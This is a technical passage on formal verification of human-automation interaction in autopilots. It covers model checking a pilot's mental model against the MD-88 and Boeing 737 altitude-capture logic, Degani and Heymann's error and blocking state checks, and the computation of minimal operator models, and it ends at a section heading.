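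A model of the mode logic that leaves out the control laws can also miss dangerous differences between modes. In June 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a test flight that simulated an engine failure. Butler and colleagues report that the autopilot had unexpectedly entered its altitude acquisition mode, the only mode without pitch protection. A search of the mode logic could have flagged the transition but not the missing protection, and they concluded that future models would need to include the basic properties of the control laws.

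Sometimes the danger is that an indirect transition fails to happen. Aviation Today describes a Korean Airlines crew who had selected a mode that would follow their planned track once the aircraft came within 7.5 miles of it. The aircraft never came close enough, so the autopilot stayed in heading mode. The crew may have assumed that the mode had changed as it normally did, which is the usual explanation. A search for indirect transitions would find this one, but only as a change the autopilot might make unexpectedly, not as one the crew might wrongly assume it had made.

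It is also unclear how well the six categories predict confusion in a new design. They come from designs that have caused trouble before, which is good evidence that these features can confuse people. Estimating how often they do would also require counting the designs in which the same features caused no trouble, and incident reports do not record those. The list is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for comparing the safety of two autopilots by counting their flagged features.

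The NASA and Rockwell Collins team dealt with some of these limits by connecting an executable version of the model to a mock-up of the flight deck, so that pilots, designers and human-factors experts could press the buttons and watch the modes change on a diagram. Leveson's group later took a broader approach. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis that covers people and organisations as well as software. The analysis starts from the losses that designers want to prevent, which gives them a reason to examine some features before others.

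The group had recognised the need for a model of the operator much earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues, who included Leveson, wrote that one lesson of the MD-88 study was that the formal specification "was not enough" to identify such errors, and that analysts also needed a simple model of how the operator views the software. For example, the specification includes both indirect transitions in the MD-88 logic, but not what the pilot expects. A pilot who thinks an armed capture lasts until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude will expect the change to altitude hold on arrival, but will not expect the capture to be disarmed 900 feet below.

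## Running the automation against a model of the pilot's beliefs

An analyst can write down what the pilot expects as a second state machine and run it alongside the specification. Each state of this composite model pairs an actual state of the autopilot with the state the pilot believes it is in. Rushby did this for the kill-the-capture event in a paper he presented in 1999 and published in 2002, using a program to search every state the composite model could reach for one where the actual and believed states do not match.

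### The rules of the model

The autopilot has two variables. *Pitch mode* is vertical speed, air speed, altitude capture or altitude hold, and *capture armed* is true or false. The pilot has one variable, *ideal capture*, which is true when the pilot believes the autopilot is set to stop the climb at the selected altitude. Together the variables allow 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The model contains no altitudes, speeds or rates of climb, because the only flight information needed to model mode changes is whether the aircraft is near the selected altitude or has reached it.

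Six rules change the variables. Four are pilot actions and two are flight events.

| Rule | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Pitch mode becomes vertical speed | None |
| Pilot selects air speed | Pitch mode becomes air speed | None |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Pitch mode becomes altitude hold | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture armed switches between true and false | Ideal capture switches too |
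| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | If capture armed is true, pitch mode becomes altitude capture and capture armed becomes false | None |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If capture armed is true or pitch mode is altitude capture, pitch mode becomes altitude hold and capture armed becomes false | Ideal capture becomes false |

The fifth rule has no effect on the pilot's belief, which is how the captain's two-rule picture enters the model.

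The analyst must also say what it means for belief and autopilot to agree. The autopilot is set to level off in two situations: when the capture is armed, and when it is already flying the capture curve. Rushby therefore required the following condition, called an invariant, to hold in every state:

> Ideal capture is true exactly when capture armed is true or pitch mode is altitude capture.

The model checker Murphi starts with the capture off in both machines. It applies every rule to that state and to each new state it reaches, until it finds no more new states or reaches one that breaks the invariant. If a state breaks the invariant, Murphi prints the sequence of rules that led to it, known as a counterexample.

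Any rule can apply at any time, so the model includes sequences that no aircraft could fly, such as reaching the altitude and then nearing it. Rushby left these in deliberately. If the loose model never breaks the invariant, a more realistic model, which allows fewer sequences, cannot break it either. This reasoning works for claims that a bad state never occurs, but not for claims that something will eventually happen. The loose model occasionally produces a false alarm, which the analyst can remove by adding detail.

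### Three counterexamples

Murphi found the first counterexample in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer.

| Step | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | False | False | Holds |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | True | True | Holds |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | False | True | Holds |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | False | True | Fails |

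This is the simulator event without the captain's press of the airspeed button, which did not affect the outcome. The invariant fails only when the pilot touches a control.

Working through the table of rules by hand shows that any of the four pilot actions, not just choosing vertical speed, breaks the invariant, but only once the autopilot is in altitude capture mode.

Rushby and colleagues' diagrams show the same fault. The pilot treats two autopilot states as "capture active". Selecting vertical speed in these states either leaves the capture active or cancels it, depending on whether the levelling-off has begun. In the model of the pilot's beliefs, the capture always stays active.

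Rushby next changed the rules to match Leveson and Palmer's repair, which keeps the capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Murphi found another counterexample, this time with two steps. The pilot presses the capture button and then selects altitude hold. Entering altitude hold disarms the capture in the repaired autopilot, but the pilot believes it is still armed. A crew that paused a climb this way and then resumed it in vertical speed mode would have no limit on the climb.

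The original logic did not have this problem. Rushby also found it in Leveson and Palmer's own specification, so his translation had not introduced it. He did not know what a real aircraft does here, and he considered several behaviors reasonable. The search shows that the autopilot does not match the model of the pilot's beliefs, but not which of them should change. He chose to let altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it, so that the capture takes effect again when the pilot selects another climb mode.

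That version produced a third counterexample. The pilot presses the capture button, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot presses the button again to cancel. The capture is now disarmed, so the pilot expects the aircraft to keep climbing, but the autopilot is still in altitude capture mode and levels the aircraft off. The finding depends on Rushby's decision to make the button a toggle. Leveson and Palmer had specified a button that the pilot pushes in or pulls out. This sequence does not arise with that design, although Rushby suspected that the button's position could stop matching the autopilot's internal state.

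The best solution was not obvious to him, so he took a simple one, in which the autopilot ignores the capture button during altitude capture. Murphi then reported no error after exploring 7 states and applying rules 41 times, in 0.23 seconds. In three of the states the capture is off and the pitch mode is vertical speed, air speed or altitude hold, while in the other four the capture is armed and the pitch mode is one of those three or altitude capture, which never occurs with the capture off. In all seven, the pilot's belief matches the autopilot.

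### A forgetful pilot and an indicator light

So far the model has assumed that the pilot remembers perfectly, even though his picture is incomplete. David Dill, whose group at Stanford built Murphi, suggested a rule to represent an operator who remembers the wrong state. Rushby added it under the name "whoops", and it can flip the value of ideal capture at any moment. The invariant now fails in many places, since a single lapse is enough to break it.

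Rushby then gave the pilot a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed. Before each of the four actions, the pilot looks at the light and corrects ideal capture to match. The invariant still fails, because after a lapse the belief stays wrong until the next look. Rushby argued that this wrong belief matters only when the pilot acts on it, since that is when the pilot needs to predict the autopilot's response. He therefore checked for agreement only immediately after each pilot action, instead of in every state. Murphi found no errors, provided that the autopilot still ignored the capture button during altitude capture.

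He concluded that the design holds no surprises for a forgetful operator who follows the light, or for one with a reliable memory who ignores it. But only a pilot action triggers the narrower check, so it misses a pilot who wrongly remembers arming the capture. That pilot has no reason to touch a control, and the aircraft will climb through the altitude.

The model also treats looking at the light and operating the control as a single step, so nothing can happen between them. The cockpit's mode display already provided the same information as the light, but according to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the mode changed after the pilot looked at the display and before he turned the wheel.

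This simplification affects the results considerably. Suppose the analyst returns to the original autopilot logic, adds the light and the look before each action, and keeps the rule that ignores the capture button. Turning the wheel still cancels the level-off, but all four checks after pilot actions pass because the modelled pilot always sees that the light has gone out before turning the wheel. If looking and acting were separate steps, the old counterexample would return, in which the pilot looks, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then turns the wheel. Such a delay is less of a problem with the repaired logic, because the capture stays armed and the light stays on until the aircraft arrives.

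### Why the expectation is a second machine

Model checkers usually take the desired property as a formula in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always" and "eventually". Leveson and Palmer had described the pilot's expectation in words that seem to suit it: arming the capture leads eventually to reaching the altitude and holding it. As a formula, this would read roughly:

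> Always: if the capture is armed, then eventually the aircraft holds the selected altitude.

Rushby gives two reasons for not using such a formula. It is false whenever the pilot deliberately disarms the capture, and he found that exception hard to express. It also connects a mode to a physical event, so the model would have to represent climbing and how climbing changes altitude, which would make the model much more complicated. The invariant avoids this by comparing a believed mode with an actual one.

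The physical objection is the more convincing of the two. An analyst can add "or the pilot disarms the capture" to the formula, though each further exception makes it longer. The toggle button is harder to handle because the pilot's belief depends on whether the number of presses since the last arrival is odd or even, which standard linear temporal logic cannot express. A state machine can track this with a single variable.

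A formula is enough to express a simple expectation. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) examined the overspeed protection of the Airbus A320. If the aircraft flew too fast in a vertical speed descent, the autopilot switched to an "open" mode, which gives priority to airspeed and heads for the selected altitude. On an approach, crews may already have selected the altitude to climb to if they abandon the landing. If they then extended the flaps too early, the speed limit dropped below the aircraft's speed, the protection took effect, and the aircraft began to climb towards that altitude instead of descending. This happened several times in airline service.

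Crow and colleagues modelled the logic with six variables and about ten rules. They wrote the pilot's expectation in one line, which stated that the autopilot never switches to open climb during a descent. Murphi found the sequence with the flaps. They then tried a design that stays in vertical speed mode and reduces the rate of descent, and Murphi found no problem. Airbus had already made this change, so the exercise reconstructed a known incident rather than predicting a new one. They also added a state machine for the pilot's beliefs that omits the rare switch to open climb, and comparing it with the automation produced the same incident.

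### What a clean result is worth

Rushby presents the method as a way to refute designs rather than verify them. A counterexample shows a specific way the autopilot can diverge from a plausible set of beliefs, which a designer can then examine. If the check finds no counterexample, that result covers only the rules, beliefs and invariant that the analyst wrote down.

The rule that ignores the capture button contains an assumption about the pilot that is easy to miss. In Rushby's program, one rule updates both the autopilot's state and the pilot's modelled belief when the pilot presses the button. The new condition blocks the whole rule, so the belief stays unchanged, as if the pilot knew that the press had no effect. A real pilot might think that the press had worked and expect the climb to continue. Ideal capture would then be false while the autopilot was levelling off, the same disagreement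 as in the third counterexample. The clean result therefore depends on pilots knowing that the button does nothing at that point, an exception of a kind that pilots in the simulator studies often did not know.

Bredereke and Lankenau point out that Rushby codes the technical system and the mental model as a single set of rules. They prefer Buth's later version of the example, which describes the two as separate processes, and they report that Rushby came to accept that they should be separate. With separate processes, the analyst has to decide how the pilot's belief changes when the pilot presses the button, which the shared rule had settled by default. The analyst still has to find out elsewhere what pilots believe about the button.

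The invariant also misses some faults, including the rapid mode switching that Leveson and Palmer had warned their repair might cause. Rushby's final version still allows it. However often the modes alternate, the capture stays armed and the pilot believes it is armed, so Murphi reports no mismatch.

Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, and he wrote the pilot's beliefs after the event had shown which one was wrong. Finding the kill-the-capture sequence therefore shows that the search works, but it is little evidence of whether the method would have found the problem beforehand. The second counterexample is better evidence because the search found a flaw in Leveson and Palmer's repair that nobody had been looking for. Leveson and Palmer had examined the logic carefully and had not reported the flaw.

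The example's state spaces are also "almost trivially small", in Rushby's words, with no more than 14 states in any version. But he says engineers routinely use the same tools on hardware and communication protocols with tens of millions of states. The search could therefore probably handle a full autopilot, but someone would still have to write down what pilots believe about it. For the MD-11's 289 vertical transition rules, that would take far more than one true-or-false variable. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined model checking with a simulation to find problems between pilots and automation early in design.

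The model represents only a small part of what happens in a pilot's mind. Rushby says it cannot find problems caused by operators having trouble recalling the right mental model or having too much to attend to. The whoops rule produces the effect of a lapse but cannot show when lapses are likely.

### Rushby's reply about implausible pilots

Nobody knows whether a real pilot holds the beliefs in the model, but Rushby (2001) argues in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* that this matters less than it seems. He attributes most reported surprises to automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately", rather than to one operator's peculiar mistake. If he is right, a generic set of beliefs will expose the bad design, because any other reasonable set would fail too.

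His best support comes from a Boeing 737 autopilot, which he analysed in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001). When this autopilot begins to level off, it stores the aircraft's current altitude. If the pilot then selects a new altitude, the response depends on how that altitude compares with the stored one. For example, an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet might begin levelling off at 25,000, and the pilot might change the selection while passing 26,000. The aircraft descends to the new altitude if it is 25,500 feet, but climbs without limit if it is 24,500.

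Rushby first tried the belief that the autopilot will capture any altitude the pilot selects, which is true in most common situations. With Murphi, he found cases where the aircraft instead climbed or descended without limit. He then tried the belief the training manual suggests, that the autopilot returns to its ordinary vertical speed rules, and found surprises in the opposite direction. No compromise between the two beliefs can work, because the cockpit does not show the stored altitude. A pilot could in theory watch for the mode change and note the altimeter reading then, but Rushby considers this unrealistic in flight. His reply therefore works in this case without any claim about what particular pilots think.

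The MD-88 event is weaker support. Rushby includes it among the designs whose behaviour depends on changes invisible to the operator, but the mode display showed when the autopilot entered altitude capture and when the capture was disarmed. A pilot who knew one more rule, that an armed capture ends when the levelling-off begins, could have tracked Rushby's version of the autopilot correctly. The difficulty was learning that rule and noticing the change in time. A designer may reasonably decide that this is too much to expect of pilots, but that judgement about people cannot come from the search.

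Rushby also doesn't count how many reported surprises fit his description. He cites three autopilots, all chosen because they had already caused trouble. Some of the gaps in pilots' knowledge that Sarter and Woods found concern behaviour that a short rule can describe. For example, some pilots didn't know that the autothrottle would push the levers forward again during an aborted takeoff. For such surprises, it matters a great deal which beliefs the analyst writes down.

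### Checking a pilot from one aircraft against another

Pilots who change aircraft bring expectations from the old one. Rushby proposes checking a mental model from one aircraft, such as the A320, against the automation of another, such as the A340. The analyst would keep the rules for the pilot's beliefs, replace the rules for the autopilot, and state which modes of the new aircraft correspond to which modes of the old one. Each counterexample would be a situation to cover when pilots convert to the new type.

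The overspeed protection would be a suitable first test. Crow and colleagues report that the A340 has the revised protection by default, while Airbus offered it to A320 customers as a package. A pilot who had learned on an A340 that the autopilot stays in vertical speed mode could therefore be surprised by an unmodified A320. Running a model of that pilot's beliefs against the unmodified A320's logic should produce the sequence in which extending the flaps early turns a descent into a climb.

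Crow and colleagues suggest a similar check during design. Once analysts have confirmed that a simple mental model is adequate for a current aircraft, they can run it against the specification of the next one and find where the two diverge before the new aircraft is built. Both proposals avoid some of the guesswork about what pilots believe, because they start from a model that has proved adequate for an existing machine. They still assume that pilots learned that model and apply it unchanged to the new machine. A pilot halfway through conversion training may combine parts of the old aircraft's model with parts of the new one's, and neither model would represent that mixture.

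## Checking whether the display and manual tell the operator enough

Rushby wrote the pilot's beliefs himself, so his counterexamples don't show whether real pilots hold them. Asaf Degani, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, took the beliefs from the manual instead. They asked whether an operator who has learned everything in the manual and misses nothing on the display could still be wrong about what the machine is doing or will do next. If so, the designer has not given the operator enough information, and paying closer attention will not help.

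Degani, Heymann and colleagues outlined the approach in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (2000) and tried it on an airliner's autopilot. Degani and Heymann presented it as a general method in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002).

### The four inputs

The method needs a machine model, a task specification, an interface and an operator model. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani illustrate them with a simplified vehicle transmission.

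The machine model is a state machine with eight states. Low gear has three torque levels (L1, L2 and L3), medium gear has two (M1 and M2) and high gear has three (H1, H2 and H3). The transmission moves between the torque levels of a gear automatically, and the driver changes gear with a lever. Pushing the lever up selects medium gear from L1 or L2, but high gear from L3.

The task specification divides the machine's states into classes that the operator must be able to tell apart, which in this example are the three gears. The driver must always know which gear the transmission is in and which it is about to enter. The torque level matters only when it affects the current or next gear.

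The interface lists the events that the operator can cause or can see on the display. One possible interface for the transmission includes only the driver's lever movements, while another also shows each automatic change of torque level.

The operator model is a smaller state machine that describes what the manual says. It uses only the events in the interface, and each of its states identifies the class the machine is in. With the lever-only interface, the operator model might have three states called Low, Medium and High. A driver cannot use this model to predict what pushing the lever up from Low will do, because that depends on a torque level the driver does not see.

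It seems a designer could fix this completely by reporting the automatic changes and splitting Low in two. Pushing the lever up leads to medium gear from Low-1 and to high gear from Low-2.

### Running the two models together

To test it, the analyst combines the machine model and the operator model into a composite model. Rushby had to write out how each event changed the pilot's belief, but in this method the interface determines the change by how much of each event it shows the operator.

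Suppose the machine is in state *q*, the operator model is in state *p*, and an event takes the machine from *q* to *q′*.

| Kind of event | What the operator sees | What the operator model must do | Step in the composite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The event itself | Follow a transition with the same name from *p* to some state *p′* | (*q*, *p*) to (*q′*, *p′*) |
| Masked | Only that some event in a group has occurred | Follow a transition with the group's name from *p* to some state *p′* | (*q*, *p*) to (*q′*, *p′*) |
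| Unobserved | Nothing | Stay in *p* | (*q*, *p*) to (*q′*, *p*) |

The analyst starts with the initial states of both models and applies these rules to every pair they can reach. The search looks for two kinds of fault. An error state is a pair in which the operator model indicates a different class from the one the machine is actually in:

> class(*p*) ≠ class(*q*)

A blocking state is a pair in which the machine can perform an observed or masked event but the operator model has no transition for it. The display would then show something that, according to the manual, cannot happen at that point. The operator model and interface are correct for the task if the composite model contains no error or blocking states.

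The transmission with the split low gear fails after two events. Starting from the pair (L1, Low-1), the transmission shifts automatically to L2, the display shows the shift, and the operator model moves to Low-2. The driver then pushes the lever up. The machine enters medium gear because L2 still leads there, but the operator model enters High, so the pair is now (M1, High), which is an error state.

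The driver saw both events and followed the manual. The designer was right to split low gear, but the operator model changes state after one automatic shift, while the lever's effect changes only at L3.

### A machine with five states

The transmission's error state appears almost immediately, but in an abstract example from the 2002 paper, the two models agree for several steps first. The machine has states 1 to 5, and the operator model has states A, B and C. The operator has to know whether the machine is in state 4. C means that it is, and A and B mean that it is in another state. The operator can see every event except µ.

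The composite model starts in the pair 1A, and one run through it goes as follows.

| Event | Machine | Operator model | Do the classes agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | A | Yes, both are outside state 4 |
| First event | 3 | B | Yes |
| Second event | 5 | A | Yes |
| Third event | 1 | B | Yes |
| Event α | 4 | B | No, this is an error state |

After the third event the machine is back in state 1, but the operator model, which started in A, is in B. The operator's belief about the task is still true, since the machine is outside state 4. But the operator model now gives a false prediction, because α leaves the model in B while taking the machine from state 1 to state 4.

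The operator could observe every event in this run. The operator model changed state at each of the first three steps, and an unobserved event never changes its state. Event α is also in the interface. A person who watched the display and reasoned from the manual without error would therefore reach the same false belief.

The composite model reaches 11 of the 15 possible pairs. Besides 4B, it contains one other error state, 3C, in which the operator wrongly believes the machine is in state 4. If state 4 were dangerous, 3C would be a false alarm and 4B a missed danger. The method counts both as errors because the task is to know which class the machine is in.

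The pair 3A is a blocking state. The classes agree, because state 3 and A are both outside state 4. But the machine can perform the events β and γ in state 3, and the operator model has no transition for either from A. If β occurs, the operator cannot work out from the manual what the machine is doing. A check that only compared current beliefs with current states would not detect 3A.

A different operator model, also with three states, passes both tests on the same machine. Three states are therefore enough for this task, and the original model failed because of how it used them. A designer can repair a faulty operator model by adding detail to the manual, but may also be able to correct it without making the manual longer. The same researchers later developed a way to compute such operator models automatically.

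### Resetting the altitude during a level-off

Degani and colleagues applied the approach to part of the autopilot of an unnamed modern airliner. With support from an aircraft manufacturer, they built the machine model from extensive flight simulations of the autopilot. They took the operator model from the manufacturer's training manuals. The example is therefore stronger evidence about a real design than Rushby's MD-88 model. The task required the pilot to be able to tell at all times whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the altitude set on the control panel.

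In this autopilot, vertical speed mode covers two states. In one, the aircraft climbs or descends to the selected altitude and levels off, while in the other it keeps climbing or descending without any limit. The mode display shows "Vertical Speed" for both.

The pilot can still tell them apart by comparing the selected altitude with the current altitude. If the selected altitude is below the aircraft in a climb or above it in a descent, the aircraft will not level off. This behavior is consistent with the manual, but Degani and colleagues report that many pilots are unaware of it and have been surprised when the aircraft failed to capture the altitude.

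Once in capture mode, the autopilot compares any newly selected altitude with the altitude at which the capture began, which is the rule Rushby analysed on the Boeing 737. The manual describes the autopilot as if it still used the aircraft's current altitude for this comparison.

Degani and Heymann explain the difference with illustrative numbers. An aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet in vertical speed mode, and the autopilot enters capture mode at 7,000 feet. At 8,500 feet, the air traffic controller tells the crew to descend to a lower altitude, and they select that altitude on the control panel.

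| New altitude | Compared with the aircraft at 8,500 feet | Compared with the start of capture at 7,000 feet | What the manual implies | What the autopilot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 feet | Behind | Ahead | Keeps climbing | Descends and levels off at 8,000 feet |
| 6,000 feet | Behind | Behind | Keeps climbing | Keeps climbing without limit |

In both cases the pilot turns the altitude knob to a value below the aircraft's current altitude, but the machine treats these as two different events. They are masked events because the pilot knows that the altitude setting has changed but cannot tell which of the two has occurred.

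In the composite model, two transitions out of capture mode therefore have the same label. Both lead to vertical speed mode, but only one includes a level-off. Whichever result an operator model predicts, it will sometimes be wrong, which produces an error state. Degani and colleagues found a similar ambiguity elsewhere in the autopilot, where turning the vertical speed wheel during one form of altitude hold could have either of two results.

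### Why the pilot cannot work out the missing altitude

A pilot might hope to estimate where the capture began. But that altitude varies from one climb to the next. The memorandum gives the condition that starts the capture, which for a climb amounts to:

> height remaining = *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the rate of climb and *a* is the vertical acceleration the autopilot uses to level off. Doubling the rate of climb makes the capture begin four times as far below the selected altitude.

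Suppose two aircraft are climbing to 9,000 feet, one at 2,000 feet per minute and the other at 4,000. Assume for illustration that both autopilots level off at a twentieth of the acceleration due to gravity. The slower aircraft starts its capture about 345 feet below the target, at 8,655 feet. The faster one starts about 1,380 feet below it, at 7,620 feet.

By 8,700 feet, both aircraft are climbing at about 1,900 feet per minute because they are following the same final curve. If both crews now select 8,000 feet, the aircraft that had been climbing faster will descend and capture it. The other will continue climbing without limit. The altimeter, the rate of climb and the mode display gave the two crews the same readings before they turned the knob. A pilot who remembered the earlier rate of climb could calculate the difference, but nobody would expect a crew to do this while answering a controller.

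### The pilot report

A search of the US voluntary reporting system found several incidents in which crews had changed the selected altitude on this autopilot during a capture. In one, an aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when the controller cleared it to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in capture mode. The first officer selected 24,000 feet, which cancelled the capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute.

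No altitude warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed the slow climb. When the controller asked for their altitude, they were at 28,500 feet, 4,500 feet above their target altitude. At a steady 300 feet per minute, the climb from 26,500 feet would have taken nearly seven minutes.

The report confirms that the autopilot can behave as the machine model says, but it is weaker evidence that the undisplayed altitude caused the problem. The aircraft was already above the new setting of 24,000 feet, so the rule in the manual also predicted that it would keep climbing. The crew may not have known that rule, or may have known it and not applied it.

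The manual and the autopilot disagree only when the new altitude lies between the altitude where the capture began and the aircraft's current altitude. According to the manual, the autopilot will not capture an altitude in that range, but it does. Such cases could still contribute to later incidents. A pilot who has seen the autopilot return to a lower altitude several times may reasonably expect it to do so again, and will be wrong when the next setting is a little lower. It is unclear from the pilot report whether this crew had seen this happen.

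### What training can and cannot fix

The obvious response is to teach pilots the real rule, which Degani and Heymann found was missing from both the manual and pilots' initial training. Suppose an airline does this, and every pilot knows to compare the new altitude with the altitude at which the capture began.

The pilot still needs to know that second altitude. No display shows it before or after the mode change, so the pilot would have to read it from the altimeter at that moment, which Rushby also considered unrealistic. Training has corrected the operator model, but the composite model still contains the ambiguity because the interface has not changed.

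The operator needs both the value on the display and the rule in the manual, so changing only the display would not be enough either. If the cockpit showed the altitude at which the capture began but the manual never explained its purpose, the pilot would have no reason to connect that number with the altitude knob.

Degani and Heymann suggest displaying either the hidden altitude or an indicator of whether the capture will take place. The indicator would be less work for the pilot, who would otherwise have to compare two altitudes. A designer could also change the autopilot so that the hidden altitude no longer matters.

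Their claim that further training cannot sufficiently resolve the problem is correct for the task they specified, predicting whether the aircraft will level off. Training might still prevent some altitude deviations. An airline could teach crews to assume that, during a capture, the autopilot will ignore any altitude they select that the aircraft has already passed, and to start the descent themselves. That habit would have helped the crew at 26,500 feet. But crews would still be unable to predict what the autopilot will do, and they would have to remember a precaution that is sometimes unnecessary.

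### What the method assumes

Degani and Heymann assume that the machine's behaviour is deterministic, that the task is fully specified, and that an analyst can formally model both the machine's behaviour and the operator's knowledge. The earlier memorandum adds that the control panel must let the operator carry out every specified task.

A deterministic machine always responds in the same way to a given event in a given state, so an analyst can learn from a failed check. If the composite model shows that turning the altitude knob can have two results, the machine must have been in two different states, or received two different inputs, that the operator could not distinguish. The analyst can then look for the missing fact and display it.

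If the machine could respond in two ways from exactly the same state, even a display of its complete internal state might not let the operator predict its next mode. But with a deterministic machine, at least one correct solution always exists because, as Heymann and Degani point out, the designer could give the operator the full machine model and report every event, though nobody could use such an interface on a large system.

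The result also depends on the task specification. In the autopilot case, the analysts put vertical speed mode with a level-off in a different class from vertical speed mode without one. If they had only required the pilot to identify the mode name on the display, both would have been in the same class. Resetting the altitude during a capture would then always lead to "Vertical Speed", and the check would not report the ambiguity. A designer who overlooks a distinction that matters can leave it out of both the display and the specification, and the check will not reveal the omission.

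This requirement is still easier to meet than the one in Rushby's analysis. Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, objects that Rushby's analyst must already have some idea where the operator's belief might differ from the machine's actual state to write the invariant. Degani and Heymann's analyst has to specify what the operator needs to know, but doesn't have to predict which setting or mode change might cause the misunderstanding.

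The modelled pilot knows the whole manual, including consequences that Degani and colleagues say only a careful reader would deduce. This assumption makes the check easier to pass, so a failure is a serious finding, since even an ideal reader would be misled. Passing the check shows only that the necessary information is available.

The same autopilot has a "Change Level" mode, in which the aircraft will reach any altitude the pilot selects, even one it has already passed. After the autopilot moves from this mode into capture, selecting a new altitude puts it in vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft is no longer certain to level off. Degani and colleagues found no formal discrepancy between the manual and the autopilot here, but they still expected the mode change to surprise pilots, because an automatic transition has changed what the altitude knob does.

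The blocking test also finds only events that the machine can perform and the operator model excludes, so it misses commands that the operator model allows and the machine lacks. An analyst can cover some of these by modeling commands the machine ignores as events that change nothing. Combéfis later defined a stricter property, full control, which requires the operator to know exactly which commands are available and to allow for every observable event the machine might produce.

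Finally, the method checks what the display contains, not what the operator perceives. Heymann and Degani deliberately leave out how the interface presents information and the operator's cognitive limits. An event counts as observed as soon as the interface reports it, whether by a loud warning or by a word disappearing from a small window. In the kill-the-capture event, the method would count even the last-moment change on the mode display as observed, so a modelled pilot who knew the full rule would have realised at once that the wheel would cancel the level-off. Other researchers have since defined mode confusion in a way that allows for imperfect perception.

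## Computing an interface that is sufficient for the task

When a manual or display fails the check, the designer still has to work out a better one. *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (Heymann and Degani, 2007) presents an algorithm that takes the machine model and the task specification and computes the smallest operator model that produces no error or blocking states. From this model, the algorithm derives the events that the display has to report.

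### Reducing the transmission by hand

The algorithm searches for machine states that the operator never needs to tell apart. Two states are compatible if they belong to the same task class and every event that can happen in both leads to compatible states. An event that can happen in only one of them does not affect compatibility, because a merged state can include it without contradiction.

The transmission from the previous section has eight states, which form 28 pairs. The driver must always know the gear, which rules out the 21 pairs whose states are in different gears. For the other seven, we assume that each lever movement puts the transmission in the new gear's lowest torque level.

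| Pair | Events possible in both states | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 | Lever up leads to M1 and H1 | No |
| L2, L3 | Lever up leads to M1 and H1 | No |
| L1, L2 | Lever up leads to M1 from both; automatic upshift leads to L2 and L3 | No, because L2 and L3 are not |
| M1, M2 | Lever up leads to H1 from both; lever down leads to L1 from both | Yes |
| H1, H3 | Lever down leads to M1 from both | Yes |
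| H1, H2 | Lever down leads to M1 from both; automatic upshift leads to H2 and H3 | Yes, if H2 and H3 are |
| H2, H3 | Lever down leads to M1 from both; automatic downshift leads to H1 and H2 | Yes, if H1 and H2 are |

The last two pairs depend on each other. The algorithm rejects a pair only when it finds a reason to, and it finds none here, so both stay compatible.

Next, the algorithm collects the largest sets whose members are all compatible with one another: {L1}, {L2}, {L3}, {M1, M2} and {H1, H2, H3}. It then chooses a cover, a selection of these sets that includes every machine state at least once. The cover must also be closed, meaning that any event possible in a set leads all its members into a single chosen set. Only one such cover exists for the transmission. Each chosen set becomes a state of the operator model.

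| Operator model | Machine | Lever up | Lever down | Automatic upshift | Automatic downshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low A | L1 | Medium | – | Low B | – |
| Low B | L2 | Medium | – | Low C | Low A |
| Low C | L3 | High | – | – | Low B |
| Medium | M1, M2 | High | Low A | Medium | Medium |
| High | H1, H2, H3 | – | Medium | High | High |

The operator model that failed earlier split low gear into two states, but this result shows that it needed three. A driver who does not know whether the transmission is in L1 or L2 cannot predict which gear the lever will lead to after one more upshift.

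The table also shows that the display can omit automatic shifts in medium and high gear, because they never change the operator model's state. In low gear, the display has to signal upshifts and downshifts separately, because they lead from Low B to different states. One signal can cover two events if they always lead to the same state.

The number of states the driver needs depends on how the analyst names the events at the start. Suppose the display used different signals for the shift between L1 and L2 and the shift between L2 and L3. L1 and L2 would then share only the lever movement, which leads to M1 from both, so they could merge. The driver would need four states instead of five, and a single light for L3 would be enough.

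### Overlapping groups and rival answers

Combéfis traces the grouping method to one that Paull and Unger published in 1959. The method is harder to apply when the compatible sets overlap. In one of his examples, with seven states A to G, the largest compatible sets are {A, G}, {B, C, D, G}, {C, F, G} and {E, F, G}. The operator model needs all four. Although {A, G}, {B, C, D, G} and {E, F, G} together include every state, one event leads from {B, C, D, G} to both C and F, and only {C, F, G} contains both.

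A machine can also have more than one smallest model. Another of his examples works like a machine with three start buttons. A lamp may come on after the operator presses the left or right button, but never after the middle one. Once the lamp is on, the next available command depends on whether the operator pressed left or right. The state after the middle button is compatible with each of the other two states, but those two are not compatible with each other. The designer can group the middle state with either the left or the right one, which gives two different five-state models of the same six-state machine.

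Comparing pairs takes little computation, but choosing the smallest closed cover can take time exponential in the number of states. Eight states have 255 non-empty subsets, and 40 states have more than a trillion. Most subsets are eliminated early, as they were for the transmission, but a program that must guarantee the smallest cover may still have to compare a very large number of them.

### The full-control property

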